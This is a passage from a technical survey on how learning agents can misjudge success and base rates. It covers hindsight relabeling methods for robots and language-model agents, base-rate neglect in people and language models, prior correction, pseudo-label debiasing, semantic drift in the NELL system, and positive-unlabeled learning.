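although the safe action would have earned 1 every time. The losing gambles never appear among the examples of how to earn 1, and a larger dataset contains the same proportions. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, increasing the data from 250,000 to five million frames did not improve the policy.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that an episode achieved it gives no information about how chance events turned out. A high return seldom meets this condition. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes using a network trained to capture the agent's behavior while leaving out anything that would help predict the environment's random responses. In the gambling task, a group might contain every episode with the same action, whether the gamble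 won or lost. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the policy on those averages.

The best possible average score in each task is 1. On the gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and the return-conditioned policy scored −0.02. On 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the return-conditioned policy scored 0.57. Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the average value of each action, also scored 1.0 on the gambling task but 0.70 on 2048. Paster and colleagues note that most benchmarks for this kind of learning have nearly fixed results, which hides the problem. ESPER may fail when the network cannot learn to predict the environment well enough to separate luck from behavior.

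### When a language model names the goal

A robot arm can read the goal it achieved from the position of the box. When tasks are described in words, as they are for a language-model agent, relabeling a failed attempt requires guessing which other task the attempt completed.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, gives the example of an agent that has to find a supplier below a price limit. It compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the limit. The attempt fails, but it is a good example of comparing suppliers. AgentHER relabels such attempts in four stages:

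1. It classifies the failure and discards attempts with serious faults, such as invented observations.
2. It lists what the agent actually achieved, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. One language model writes a new task that the attempt would satisfy and rates its own confidence. A second model, from a different developer, checks the match. Both ratings normally have to reach a threshold, and the first model can try up to three times.
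4. It converts the accepted pairs into training data.

If no candidate passes both models' checks, AgentHER can still keep one based only on the first model's rating, as long as that rating is at least 80% of the usual threshold.

Ding had three annotators check a sample of the relabeled attempts. They judged 97.1% of the accepted labels valid on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, and 96.0% on ToolBench, where agents call online tools. When one model judged the labels instead of two, the figures were 94.1% and 92.3%. These samples are fairly small. On WebArena, four of the 137 accepted labels were invalid, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, and the advantage of the second model is uncertain. The filter also discarded some good data, since over a third of the rejected labels in the sample were valid.

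The next table shows how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, performed on 200 WebArena tasks that Ding had kept out of the training data.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts with their original tasks | 13.9% | – |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% | – |
| AgentHER with randomly assigned tasks | 20.4% | – |
| AgentHER without the confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
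| AgentHER with one judging model | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| AgentHER with two judging models | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Across four models and both benchmarks, AgentHER gained 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. Part of that gain may not depend on the labels. Training on attempts with randomly assigned tasks still did 2.6 points better than training on successes alone, perhaps because the model saw many more examples of how to operate a website. The other 6.1 points of the gain in the table required tasks that fit the attempts.

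Ding also repeated the cycle, using the trained model to produce the next set of failures. Success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. Ding attributes the decline to the better model's failures being harder to reuse.

### Relabeling videos of a robot

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies hindsight relabeling to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The robot attempts each instruction eight times. As in majority-vote training, the training algorithm, GRPO, uses only differences in reward within each group of attempts, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight fail.

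When a group of eight attempts has a low average reward, a vision-language model receives the video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. It writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched no object. In a separate query, the same model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the gains.

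Xu and colleagues' trained robot closed a simulated microwave door 94% of the time. When they shuffled the new instructions between groups but left the rewards unchanged, its success rate fell to zero. The match between instruction and behavior therefore matters a great deal, but the test does not measure how many of the original labels were wrong. Using one model to both write and score the instructions may also be a weakness. In Ding's experiment, 4.4% of the labels were invalid when one model made both judgments, compared with 2.9% when two different models made them, although the samples were again small.

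In simulation, relabeling matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical arm told to put a green container in a bowl, success with relabeling rose from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO alone reached 22%. The untrained robot often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction. GRPO counted these attempts as failures, whereas relabeling used them as examples of what "pick up the tape" means.

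This method must also correct for the mismatch that Lanka and Wu described, because GRPO normally learns from actions chosen under the instruction it is training on. The exact correction multiplies a ratio of probabilities over every step of an attempt. For long attempts the product is usually close to zero, with a median of about two trillionths, and training with it did worse than GRPO alone. Xu and colleagues instead correct each step separately, which keeps training stable but, they acknowledge, introduces a small bias. The correction only adjusts for how the robot chose its actions, so it doesn't address lucky results.

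### Trying the new task again

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks a relabeled task by having the agent attempt it. The method, BREW, builds a library of written instructions from an agent's past attempts. When an attempt fails, a language model summarizes it and writes a different task that the same behavior should solve. The agent then attempts the new task from the beginning, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. About half of these attempts pass.

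This check is stricter than judging the old record because the agent has to attempt the task again. The second attempt may fail because the model described the task badly, the agent behaved differently, or the first result was luck. In each case, BREW records a failure where ordinary relabeling would have recorded a success. But the result still depends on how accurate the grader is. The original computer tasks come with hand-written programs that inspect the machine's final state, and a newly invented task has no such program unless someone writes one.

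Relabeling raised the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, from 56.8% to 61.7%, or roughly 17 more of the 349 test tasks. It also raised scores by 3.4 points on a customer-service benchmark and 1.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark. The OSWorld result comes from only about ten relabeled attempts. The relabeling version also gave the agent extra practice, so some of the benefit may come from that practice and not from the choice of tasks.

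### Accurate labels for lucky attempts

A correct label can still contribute to an inflated estimate of success. Suppose a shopping agent fails to find the right product but guesses a discount code that happens to work. The new task "apply a discount code to the order" describes the attempt accurately, and both of AgentHER's judging models would be right to accept it. But the training data would then show guessing as a successful way to get a discount. Label accuracy of 97% therefore doesn't ensure that the agent's estimates of success are sound.

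ToolBench is a likely place for this to happen because its online tools are unreliable. Tool errors made up a quarter of the failures that Ding collected there. AgentHER's simpler, rule-based failure detector discards attempts that end in such errors. If a tool works only half the time, the relabeled data will then mostly show it working, and a model trained on that data may rely on the tool too much.

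The other two systems are partly protected from this overestimate. Xu and colleagues score all eight attempts against the new instruction, so the failures stay in the data. If the robot would complete the new task 5% of the time, the attempt that inspired the instruction is a certain success and the other seven each have a 5% chance, so the expected success rate in the group is (1 + 7 × 0.05)/8, or 17%. That is higher than the true 5%, but far below the 100% that the relabeled attempt alone would suggest. In BREW, a method that works 5% of the time will usually fail the second attempt. But a method that works half the time will pass half the time, so one successful repeat is not enough to distinguish it from a method that always works.

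Ding, Xu and colleagues, and Kirtania and colleagues all measure success by how many tasks the trained agent completes. An agent can complete more tasks while still overrating its riskier actions, because new skills may more than make up for the occasional bad risk. A direct test would give a language-model agent a choice between a safe action and a risky one with known odds, relabel its failures, and compare its estimates with those odds. Schramm and colleagues' traffic-light test already does this for a simulated car, which runs the red light when its estimate is inflated.

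## How do base rates get lost when outcomes choose the examples?

Hindsight relabeling inflates an agent's success rate because the agent assigns each attempt a goal based on its result. Outcomes can also determine which observations an agent stores. A robot that saves photographs only after a jam has a detailed record of the ground that preceded jams, but no record of how often it crossed similar ground without jamming. Common, harmless ground can therefore look like a warning sign.

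### Two directions of the same question

A sign can come before most cases of an outcome even when the outcome rarely follows the sign. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a standard example from breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without it. Only 8 of the 107 positive tests, or about 7%, come from women with cancer.

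Bayes' rule converts one number into the other. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A among the cases where B holds, the rule is

P(outcome | sign) = P(sign | outcome) × P(outcome) / P(sign).

For the screening test, this gives 0.80 × 0.01 / 0.107, or about 0.07. The formula contains two base rates, one for the outcome and one for the sign. Psychologists usually define base-rate neglect as giving too little weight to the first. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that a learner can also fail to divide by the second. Suppose an outcome follows each of two signs 75% of the time, but one sign appears 24 times and the other eight times. The outcome then follows the common sign 18 times and the rare one six times, so a learner who just counts these pairings will judge the common sign three times as strong. Psychologists call this error the "cue-density effect" and have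 documented it in people since about 1980.

### A hazard memory full of grass

Suppose the building-site robot crosses 10,000 patches of ground. Of these, 100 are loose gravel, and each one causes a jam. The other 9,900 are harmless, including 3,000 patches of grass. After each jam, the robot marks the patch where it jammed and the nine before it as hazardous. These groups of ten never overlap, and each kind of harmless ground is as common before a jam as anywhere else.

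The robot marks 1,000 patches, of which 100 are hazardous, so its precision is 10%. The other 900 come from all over the harmless ground.

| Ground | Patches crossed | Patches marked | Share of the hazard memory | Share of this ground marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose gravel | 100 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Grass | 3,000 | 273 | 27% | 9.1% |
| Other harmless ground | 6,900 | 627 | 63% | 9.1% |

Grass makes up 27% of the hazard memory, nearly three times as much as gravel. But the robot marked only 9.1% of the grass it crossed as hazardous, the same share as for any other harmless ground. Bayes' rule connects the two figures: 0.273 × 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.091.

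A learner that keeps only the marked patches cannot make this calculation, because it has no record of how much grass there was. Its memory would be the same if the site had only 273 patches of grass and every one came just before a jam. Driving farther would not help, because ten times the distance would put about 2,730 patches of grass and 1,000 of gravel in the memory, the same proportion as before.

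The error matters when the robot chooses between routes. If it judges each kind of ground by its share of the hazard memory, gravel at 10% looks safer than grass at 27%, so it takes the gravel and jams. Shavit shows that some other decisions avoid this error. When a learner has records of both hazardous and safe ground and compares how likely a patch of grass is to be each, the overall frequency of grass affects both probabilities equally and cancels.

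The missing information is cheap to collect. A random sample of 300 unmarked patches would be about 30% grass, give or take five percentage points, which is enough to show that grass is no more typical of the hazard memory than of the rest of the site. A rough correction can also be enough. Shavit describes a rule called the dual-factor heuristic, which multiplies P(sign | outcome) by P(outcome | sign) and takes the square root. This amounts to applying half of each base-rate correction. In an earlier comparison of 41 models of how people judge such relationships, it fitted best. Here it gives gravel a score of 0.32 and grass 0.16, which puts them in the right order. (Shavit's own proposal, that people can make the two corrections to different degrees, is still untested.)

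### Correcting for a changed base rate

Researchers sometimes select cases by outcome on purpose. In a case-control study, they compare people who have a disease with a chosen number of people who do not, because a random sample would contain few patients if the disease is rare. They can learn from the data which features are more common among patients, but not how common the disease is, since they decided how many patients to include.

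A classifier trained on such data treats the chosen proportion as the base rate. Suppose an engineer trains the robot's classifier on all 1,000 marked patches and a random 1,000 of the 9,000 unmarked ones. The training data then include 273 marked patches of grass and about 303 unmarked ones, so the classifier estimates that grass has a 47% chance of being marked, although the true figure is 9.1%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a way to correct the predictions after training.

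The correction is easiest to derive with odds, meaning the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds given the sign = [P(sign | outcome) / P(sign | no outcome)] × base-rate odds.

Selecting cases by outcome changes the base-rate odds but leaves the ratio in brackets alone. Dividing out the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones therefore gives

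corrected odds = classifier's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

The classifier's odds for grass are 273/303, or 0.9. The training base-rate odds are 1, because half the examples were marked, and the real base-rate odds are 1,000/9,000, or 1/9. Multiplying 0.9 by 1/9 and dividing by 1 gives corrected odds of 0.1, which is a probability of 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. With more than two classes, the engineer multiplies each predicted probability by that class's real base rate, divides it by the training base rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

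Sometimes the engineer does not know the real base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's predictions on new, unlabeled data, using an iterative procedure called expectation-maximization. As Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, the idea grew out of a project to classify land cover from remote-sensing images. The procedure has three steps:

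1. Average the classifier's predictions over the new data to get a first estimate of the base rate.
2. Correct every prediction using that estimate.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose ruts appear on 90% of hazardous ground and 10% of safe ground. A classifier trained on equal numbers of hazardous and safe patches will give rutted ground a 90% chance of being hazardous and smooth ground a 10% chance. On a new site where 10% of the ground is hazardous, 18% of the patches have ruts, so the average prediction is 24%. Recomputing the predictions with 24% as the base rate lowers the average to 16%. Repeating this step with the new average gives 13%, and further repetitions gradually approach the true 10% without using any labels from the new site.

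### When the correction fails

The derivation assumes that each class looks the same in the training data as in the world. If rain covers the gravel with puddles, a classifier that learned from dry gravel may miss it, and a new base rate will not fix that. The iterative procedure can also produce a wrong base rate, because fewer patches would look like gravel and the site would appear to have become safer.

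The correction can also magnify errors in the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a patch a 99% chance of being hazardous when the evidence supports only 90%. If 1% of real ground is hazardous, the corrected probability should be about 8%, but the overconfident prediction yields 50%. Self-training often makes a model overconfident, so a model that has trained on its own guesses may need its confidence checked against true labels before the correction.

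No choice of base rate can fix labels attached to the wrong ground. The corrected 9.1% for grass accurately estimates how often the robot marks grass, but grass never causes a jam. An engineer would have to notice that all harmless ground has the same rate and treat 9.1% as the background level. A learner with only a hazard memory cannot use the correction, because it has no safe examples to calculate the odds from.

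### Unbalanced pseudo-labels from balanced data

Self-training can distort base rates even when nobody selects the examples by outcome. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labeled images per class. Every class was equally common in both the labeled and unlabeled data, so a perfect model would have assigned 5,000 images to each. The table shows four of the ten classes before and after a correction called DebiasPL.

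| Class | FixMatch: pseudo-labels | Share correct | DebiasPL: pseudo-labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 8,836 | 56% | 5,070 | 97% |
| Bird | 7,993 | 46% | 5,103 | 91% |
| Plane | 1,634 | 97% | 5,070 | 93% |
| Frog | 780 | 97% | 4,949 | 97% |

In one run, FixMatch labeled 4,088 of the 5,000 frogs as birds and 3,323 of the planes as ships. Its few "frog" labels were nearly always right, so an engineer who checked only their precision would not have noticed that the class had almost disappeared. This run was probably worse than most, since about 77% of its pseudo-labels were correct, while FixMatch averaged 86% accuracy on test images with the same number of labels.

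Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to similarity between classes. When two classes look alike, a model with a small initial preference for one can assign it most of the other's images. Training then reinforces the preference, which is also how weak classes lose accuracy. The researchers found a similar imbalance in CLIP before any self-training. On about 1.3 million photographs spread roughly evenly over 1,000 classes, CLIP assigned more than 3,500 to a single class, about three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse.

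DebiasPL keeps a running average of the probability that the model gives each class. Before it chooses a pseudo-label, it adjusts each class's logit:

adjusted logit = logit − λ × log(average probability of the class).

The setting λ controls the strength of the correction and was 0.5 in the experiments. With λ at 1, the adjustment would correct for base rates as if all classes were equally common, using the model's average prediction in place of the training base rate. Suppose the model gives an image a 70% chance of being a bird and 30% of being a frog, and its average predictions are 16% for birds and 1.6% for frogs. With λ at 0.5, the chance of a frog rises to about 58%, so the pseudo-label changes from bird to frog. With λ at 1, it would rise to 81%.

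The method also changes the training loss. When the model seldom predicts a class, that class's score has to exceed the other classes' scores by a wider margin before the loss becomes small. This pushes the model to learn features that separate the rare class from its neighbors.

DebiasPL raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.1% to 94.6% with 40 labels, but only from 94.9% to 95.4% with 250. Self-training CLIP with FixMatch on its own pseudo-labels reduced its accuracy on the 1,000-class photographs from 59.6% to 55.7%, while adding DebiasPL raised it to 68.3%.

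DebiasPL also helped when the classes actually differed in size. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, with a tenth of the images labeled, it raised accuracy from 67.3% to 79.2%. An older method, CReST+, had already reached 78.1% by adding more pseudo-labeled examples of rare classes. CReST+ takes the class sizes from the labeled data, so it makes no correction when those data are balanced. DebiasPL does not need the class sizes. When the labeled data were unbalanced by a factor of 200 but the unlabeled data were balanced, it raised accuracy from 72.1% to 83.5%.

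These scores come from a test set with the same number of images in each class, which favors a method that pushes predictions toward balance. A robot on a real site may meet hazardous ground so rarely that its average predicted chance of hazard is 1%. The same adjustment, with λ at 0.5, would then raise a predicted 20% chance of hazard to 71%. The average prediction reflects both the true frequency of a class and the model's bias, and the method cannot separate the two.

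### Base-rate neglect in people

The best-known evidence that people neglect base rates comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that a psychologist's file described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person described was an engineer.

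The design makes it possible to check the answers without knowing how informative a sketch is, because the odds in the second group should always be (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, times those in the first. If people in the first group answer 50%, those in the second should answer about 84%. The averages were 50% and 55%. Without a sketch, the typical answers were correct, at 30% and 70%. With a sketch that fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, both groups typically answered 50%.

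*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a much larger replication, found a weaker effect. It gave a version of the problem to 2,058 American adults, whose average answers were 52% with the lower base rate and 68% with the higher one. When the same people answered again some weeks later, the averages were 52% and 71%. They clearly used the base rate, but the first gap of 16 percentage points is only about half of what Bayes' rule requires, starting from 52%.

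Schulze and Hertwig (2022), in *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, found that 100 children and 100 adults reasoned better when they saw cases one at a time than when they read a summary of the statistics. But seeing cases one at a time does not remove base rate neglect. In an experiment reported in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people saw colored beads one by one and guessed which box the beads came from. They still gave too little weight to what they had believed before each new bead.

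People can also err in favor of the rare category. In *Errorless Irrationality*, Dome and Wills (2026) showed participants descriptions of patients with two diseases, one three times as common as the other. The diseases shared one symptom, and each had one of its own. When a new patient had both distinctive symptoms, participants chose the rare disease 67% of the time, although the base rate favored the common one. In a second experiment, participants memorized groups of shapes without category labels or feedback, and favored the rare shape 73% of the time. Dome and Wills explain both results with a model that learns by completing each pattern from its parts, so its errors come from its own predictions and not from an outside teacher.

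### Base-rate neglect in language models

Tests of whether language models neglect base rates give conflicting results, partly because they use different questions. GPT-4 answered screening-test problems correctly 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. *CogBias* (2026), however, cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people did. Some tests described as measuring base-rate neglect measure something else. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses the Linda question, which asks whether a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can never be more probable, whatever the base rates are.

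Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, collected 840 responses from GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). They told each model that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what the second answer should have been.

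Both models came close to the calculated answer, but this is little evidence of whether they used base rates. In at least 99% of trials, they put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero, which would make the surgeon the doctor whatever the base rate. Claude's answers also depended on the order of the questions. When it estimated the surgery rates first, it gave the surgeon a 100% chance of being the doctor in all 210 responses. When it estimated them last, its typical answer was 95%, which is inconsistent with the zero it then gave for nurses.

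In further experiments, both models condemned a hypothetical person who had made the same kind of inference. Applying a base rate is therefore a separate ability from accepting someone else's use of one, which could matter when one model grades another's reasoning.

*DIAG* (2026) also describes a model that ignored base rates through an arithmetic mistake. Machine A makes 60% of the items and has a 5% defect rate, while machine B makes 40% and has a 3% defect rate. Asked for the chance that a defective item came from A, the model answered 5/8, which ignores how much each machine produces. The correct answer is 5/7. The model checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but any pair of complementary probabilities would pass that check. The error is easy to miss here because the two answers are close. If machine A made only 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, while the correct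 answer would be 1.7%.

More recent evidence suggests that such errors are widespread when models answer without first reasoning in writing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several developers and release years in two settings that required updating probabilities as evidence arrived. Without written reasoning, the models did not update accurately in either setting, even when a simple formula gave the exact answer. The stronger models gave mostly consistent probabilities within one conversation, but often gave contradictory ones across separate conversations.

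Most of these problems supply the base rate or let the model estimate it from general knowledge. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models have trouble recalling base rates from memory and sometimes judge by similarity instead of applying Bayes' rule. An agent that learns from its own past has a harder problem, because it cannot infer from general knowledge how much grass it crossed on a particular site. Even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly, it needs that count, which it cannot get from a memory that contains only the patches before each jam.

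## Why do the learned categories become too broad?

A memory that contains only the patches before each jam also has no examples labeled safe, so a learner can keep widening the category "hazardous" without contradicting anything it has stored. Researchers have studied this widening most closely in programs that collect lists of words, because anyone can read such a list and spot the mistakes.

### How "anxiety" joins a list of cities

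A program can build a list of cities from a large collection of text and a few known examples, called seeds. The method, bootstrapping, has four steps:

1. Find phrases that occur next to the seeds, such as "mayor of". Each phrase, with a gap for the name, is a pattern.
2. Keep the patterns that occur with the most known members.
3. Find other words that fill the gaps in those patterns, and add the best-supported ones to the list.
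4. Return to step 1 with the longer list.

Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, give an example in which one wrong word lets in others.

| Round | Patterns | New "cities" |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | – | Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle, Cupertino |
| 1 | "mayor of …", "live in …" | San Francisco, Austin, denial |
| 2 | "… is home of", "traits such as …" | Berlin, anxiety, selfishness |

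"Live in" is a reasonable pattern for finding cities, but it also matches "live in denial." Once the learner counts "denial" as a city, it treats the phrases around that word as signs of a city. One of these is "traits such as," which leads it to add "anxiety" and "selfishness" to the list. It adds Berlin in the same round, so the list keeps gaining real cities along with character traits.

Curran, Murphy and Scholz named this process semantic drift in 2007. Each error adds new tests for membership, and those tests let in more errors. Drift can also start from a correct label. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) describes a list of women's first names that correctly adds Iris and Rose, then begins to add flowers because both names are also flowers.

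McIntosh and Curran measured drift on ten categories of biomedical terms, such as drugs and tumors. They gave each category five seeds and added five terms per round for 200 rounds. With the better of their two algorithms, 90.3% of the first 200 terms were correct, but only 62.0% of terms 801 to 1,000 were. Voting across 50 runs with different seeds raised precision to 95.1% on the early terms but only to 65.0% on the late ones. A filter that compares each new term with the earliest and latest members of the list was more successful, raising precision on long lists by more than 10%. A term that resembles only the latest members is probably a product of drift.

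Neural networks have reduced the problem but not removed it. Yan, Han and Sun (2021), in *Progressive Adversarial Learning for Bootstrapping*, trained one network to propose new members and a second to learn where the category ends at each step. Precision fell from 98.7% after five steps to 86.4% after 20 on a dataset with four categories, and from 63.0% to 48.9% on a harder one with 11.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

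The best-known case of drift comes from the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The team gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, each with 10 to 15 seed examples. NELL then searched the web for more examples.

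Four components proposed new facts. One learned text patterns, another read lists and tables on web pages, and a third classified words by their form, such as their endings. The fourth inferred relations from facts already in the database, using rules that a person had approved. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a confidence above 0.9 or several components proposed it. It then retrained the components on the enlarged database. At this stage, it never removed a fact it had accepted.

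The pattern component calculated its confidence as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted patterns that matched the word. Four patterns give 0.94, which is enough to accept a fact without support from another component. The formula treats the patterns as independent evidence, even if all four came from the same wrong member and so repeat one mistake.

Carlson and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen facts from each third of the run. The figures in the last column of the table come from applying the estimated precision to the number of facts added.

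| Rounds | Facts added | Estimated precision | Wrong facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 9,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 23,000 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 33,000 |

Drift explains only part of the decline in precision. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones would have been less reliable anyway, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. The decline also varied widely by category. Precision stayed at 100% for record labels but fell from 40% to zero for card games, where casino spam filled the web pages. Meanwhile, the number of new "card games" rose from 584 in the first third to 2,472 in the last.

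### Internet cookies

NELL's category of baked goods at first correctly included pies, breads and cakes, but then NELL added "Internet cookies". According to a New York Times article reposted by the blog Moral Machines (2010), NELL found the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies" and began treating "I deleted my …" as a sign of a baked good. When it found "I deleted my files", it classed files as probable baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result a "whole avalanche of mistakes".

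Carlson and colleagues traced a similar error in the same category. The pattern component learned the pattern "… are enabled in" from the correct member "cookies" and used it to propose "persistent cookies". The component that classifies phrases by word form had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it accepted the phrase too. NELL requires agreement because two components that err independently will seldom make the same mistake, but these two had learned from the same ambiguous word.

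The category of emotions spread even further. After 100 rounds it had 2,636 members and 490 patterns, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The earliest members included shame, guilt and regret, which came from patterns such as "tears of …". The latest members included "policy relevance", "full support" and "practical assistance". The latest patterns included "other countries have expressed …", which can be followed by "full support" as well as by an emotion such as grief.

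### Neighboring categories as a source of negatives

One remedy is to learn many categories at once and declare most of them mutually exclusive. If Boston is a city, both Boston and the pattern "mayor of" become negative examples for "scientist". Each category gains negative examples as the others grow.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, tested this on 16 categories and 14 relations. In one version, each category's new members served as negatives for other categories. In the other, each category had only a small, fixed set of negatives from the seeds. After 15 rounds, average precision for categories was 83% with shared negatives and 63% without them. For sports, the figures were 97% and 27%.

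Sharing removed errors without removing many correct members. The average category had 970 members with sharing and 1,337 without. Multiplying these sizes by average precision gives roughly 800 correct members in each version, but about 165 wrong ones with sharing and 495 without.

Some categories still drifted because the system had no category for some of the things easily confused with their members. "Country" reached 1,637 members, far more than the number of countries, and many were regions such as the Baltic Republics, for which there was no category. For "Hobby", the system learned the pattern "the types of …", and the category turned into a general list of plural nouns, with a precision of 20%. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) later reported the same weakness in NELL. Its list of machine-learning authors filled up with computer scientists from other fields,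 for which it had no categories.

An engineer can add categories just to supply negative examples. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (2007), call these stop classes and choose them to keep the learned categories from drifting in known directions. In their tests on proper names, stop classes raised average accuracy from 69% to 75%.

### A few minutes of correction

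NELL's team also began to correct it by hand. According to Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*, an article about the project, the researchers spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors. The slides by Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues give a larger figure, five minutes for each category or relation every ten rounds. At round 100 NELL had 182 categories and relations in total, so a full pass would have taken about 15 hours.

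About three-quarters of the 182 needed little or no correction. For the other 45, the quickest repair was to delete everything NELL had added after a certain round and label a few negative examples. Deleting only the first wrong member would have left the patterns NELL had learned from it and the words added through those patterns.

Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues later tested versions of NELL from 12 points between 2010 and 2016 on 31 categories and relations. NELL's accuracy improved over those years, while people made an average of only 2.4 corrections per category or relation per month. The corrections don't account for all of the improvement, because the team also added new components and NELL gained the ability to delete facts. Some errors persisted. For example, NELL still classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions on a sports team.

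Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can check whether its conclusions agree with one another, but agreement does not show that they are correct. For example, if an agent wrongly labels both "files" and "Internet cookies" as baked goods, the two labels are consistent with each other because both terms fit the pattern "I deleted my …".

### Why a rule that accepts everything fits the data

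Suppose the building-site robot stores only hazardous patches, and suppose every label is correct. The rule "all ground is hazardous" classifies every stored patch correctly. Narrower rules can fit equally well, but the data give no reason to prefer them. (A language-model agent that records only its failures can write over-general lessons for the same reason.)

Learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning, adds a random sample of unlabeled cases. Some of these belong to the category, so treating them all as negatives would be wrong. But an engineer who knows the base rate can subtract the contribution of the hidden positives.

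Let π be the base rate. The risk of a rule, meaning its average loss over all cases, is

R = π × L(members, "yes") + (1 − π) × L(non-members, "no").

Here L(members, "yes") is the average loss on members when the right answer is "yes", and the other term works the same way. The second term needs labeled non-members, which the robot does not have. But unlabeled cases are a mixture of members and non-members, so

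L(unlabeled, "no") = π × L(members, "no") + (1 − π) × L(non-members, "no").

Solving this for the missing term and substituting it into the first equation gives the standard PU risk:

R = π × L(members, "yes") + L(unlabeled, "no") − π × L(members, "no").

Every term now uses either known members or unlabeled cases. If the loss simply counts mistakes, the three losses are the share of known members that the rule rejects, the share of unlabeled cases it accepts, and the share of known members it accepts.

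Suppose 10% of the site is hazardous. A broad rule accepts all hazardous ground and 10% of safe ground, which together make up 19% of the unlabeled patches. A narrow rule accepts 60% of hazardous ground and no safe ground, which is 6% of the unlabeled patches. The broad rule's risk is 0 + 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. The narrow rule's risk is 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.04. The next table repeats the calculation for an engineer who assumes the wrong base rate.

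| Rule | Risk if π is set to 2% | Risk at the true 10% | Risk if π is set to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Broad rule | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Narrow rule | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Reject everything | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

At the true base rate, the narrow rule has the lowest risk. If the engineer assumes 30%, the broad rule wins, and if the engineer assumes 2%, the best choice is to call nothing hazardous. An overestimated base rate therefore widens the category, and an underestimated one shrinks it. (The calculation counts all mistakes equally. If a jam costs far more than a detour, the broad rule may be the better choice even at 10%.)

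An error rate cannot be negative, so the −0.11 shows that something is wrong. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues showed in 2017 that flexible neural networks can also push the estimate below zero by overfitting, even when the base rate is right. Their fix stops the estimated loss on non-members from falling below zero. In the example, this would change the risks at 30% to 0 for the broad rule and 0.12 for the narrow one, so the broad rule would still have the lower risk.

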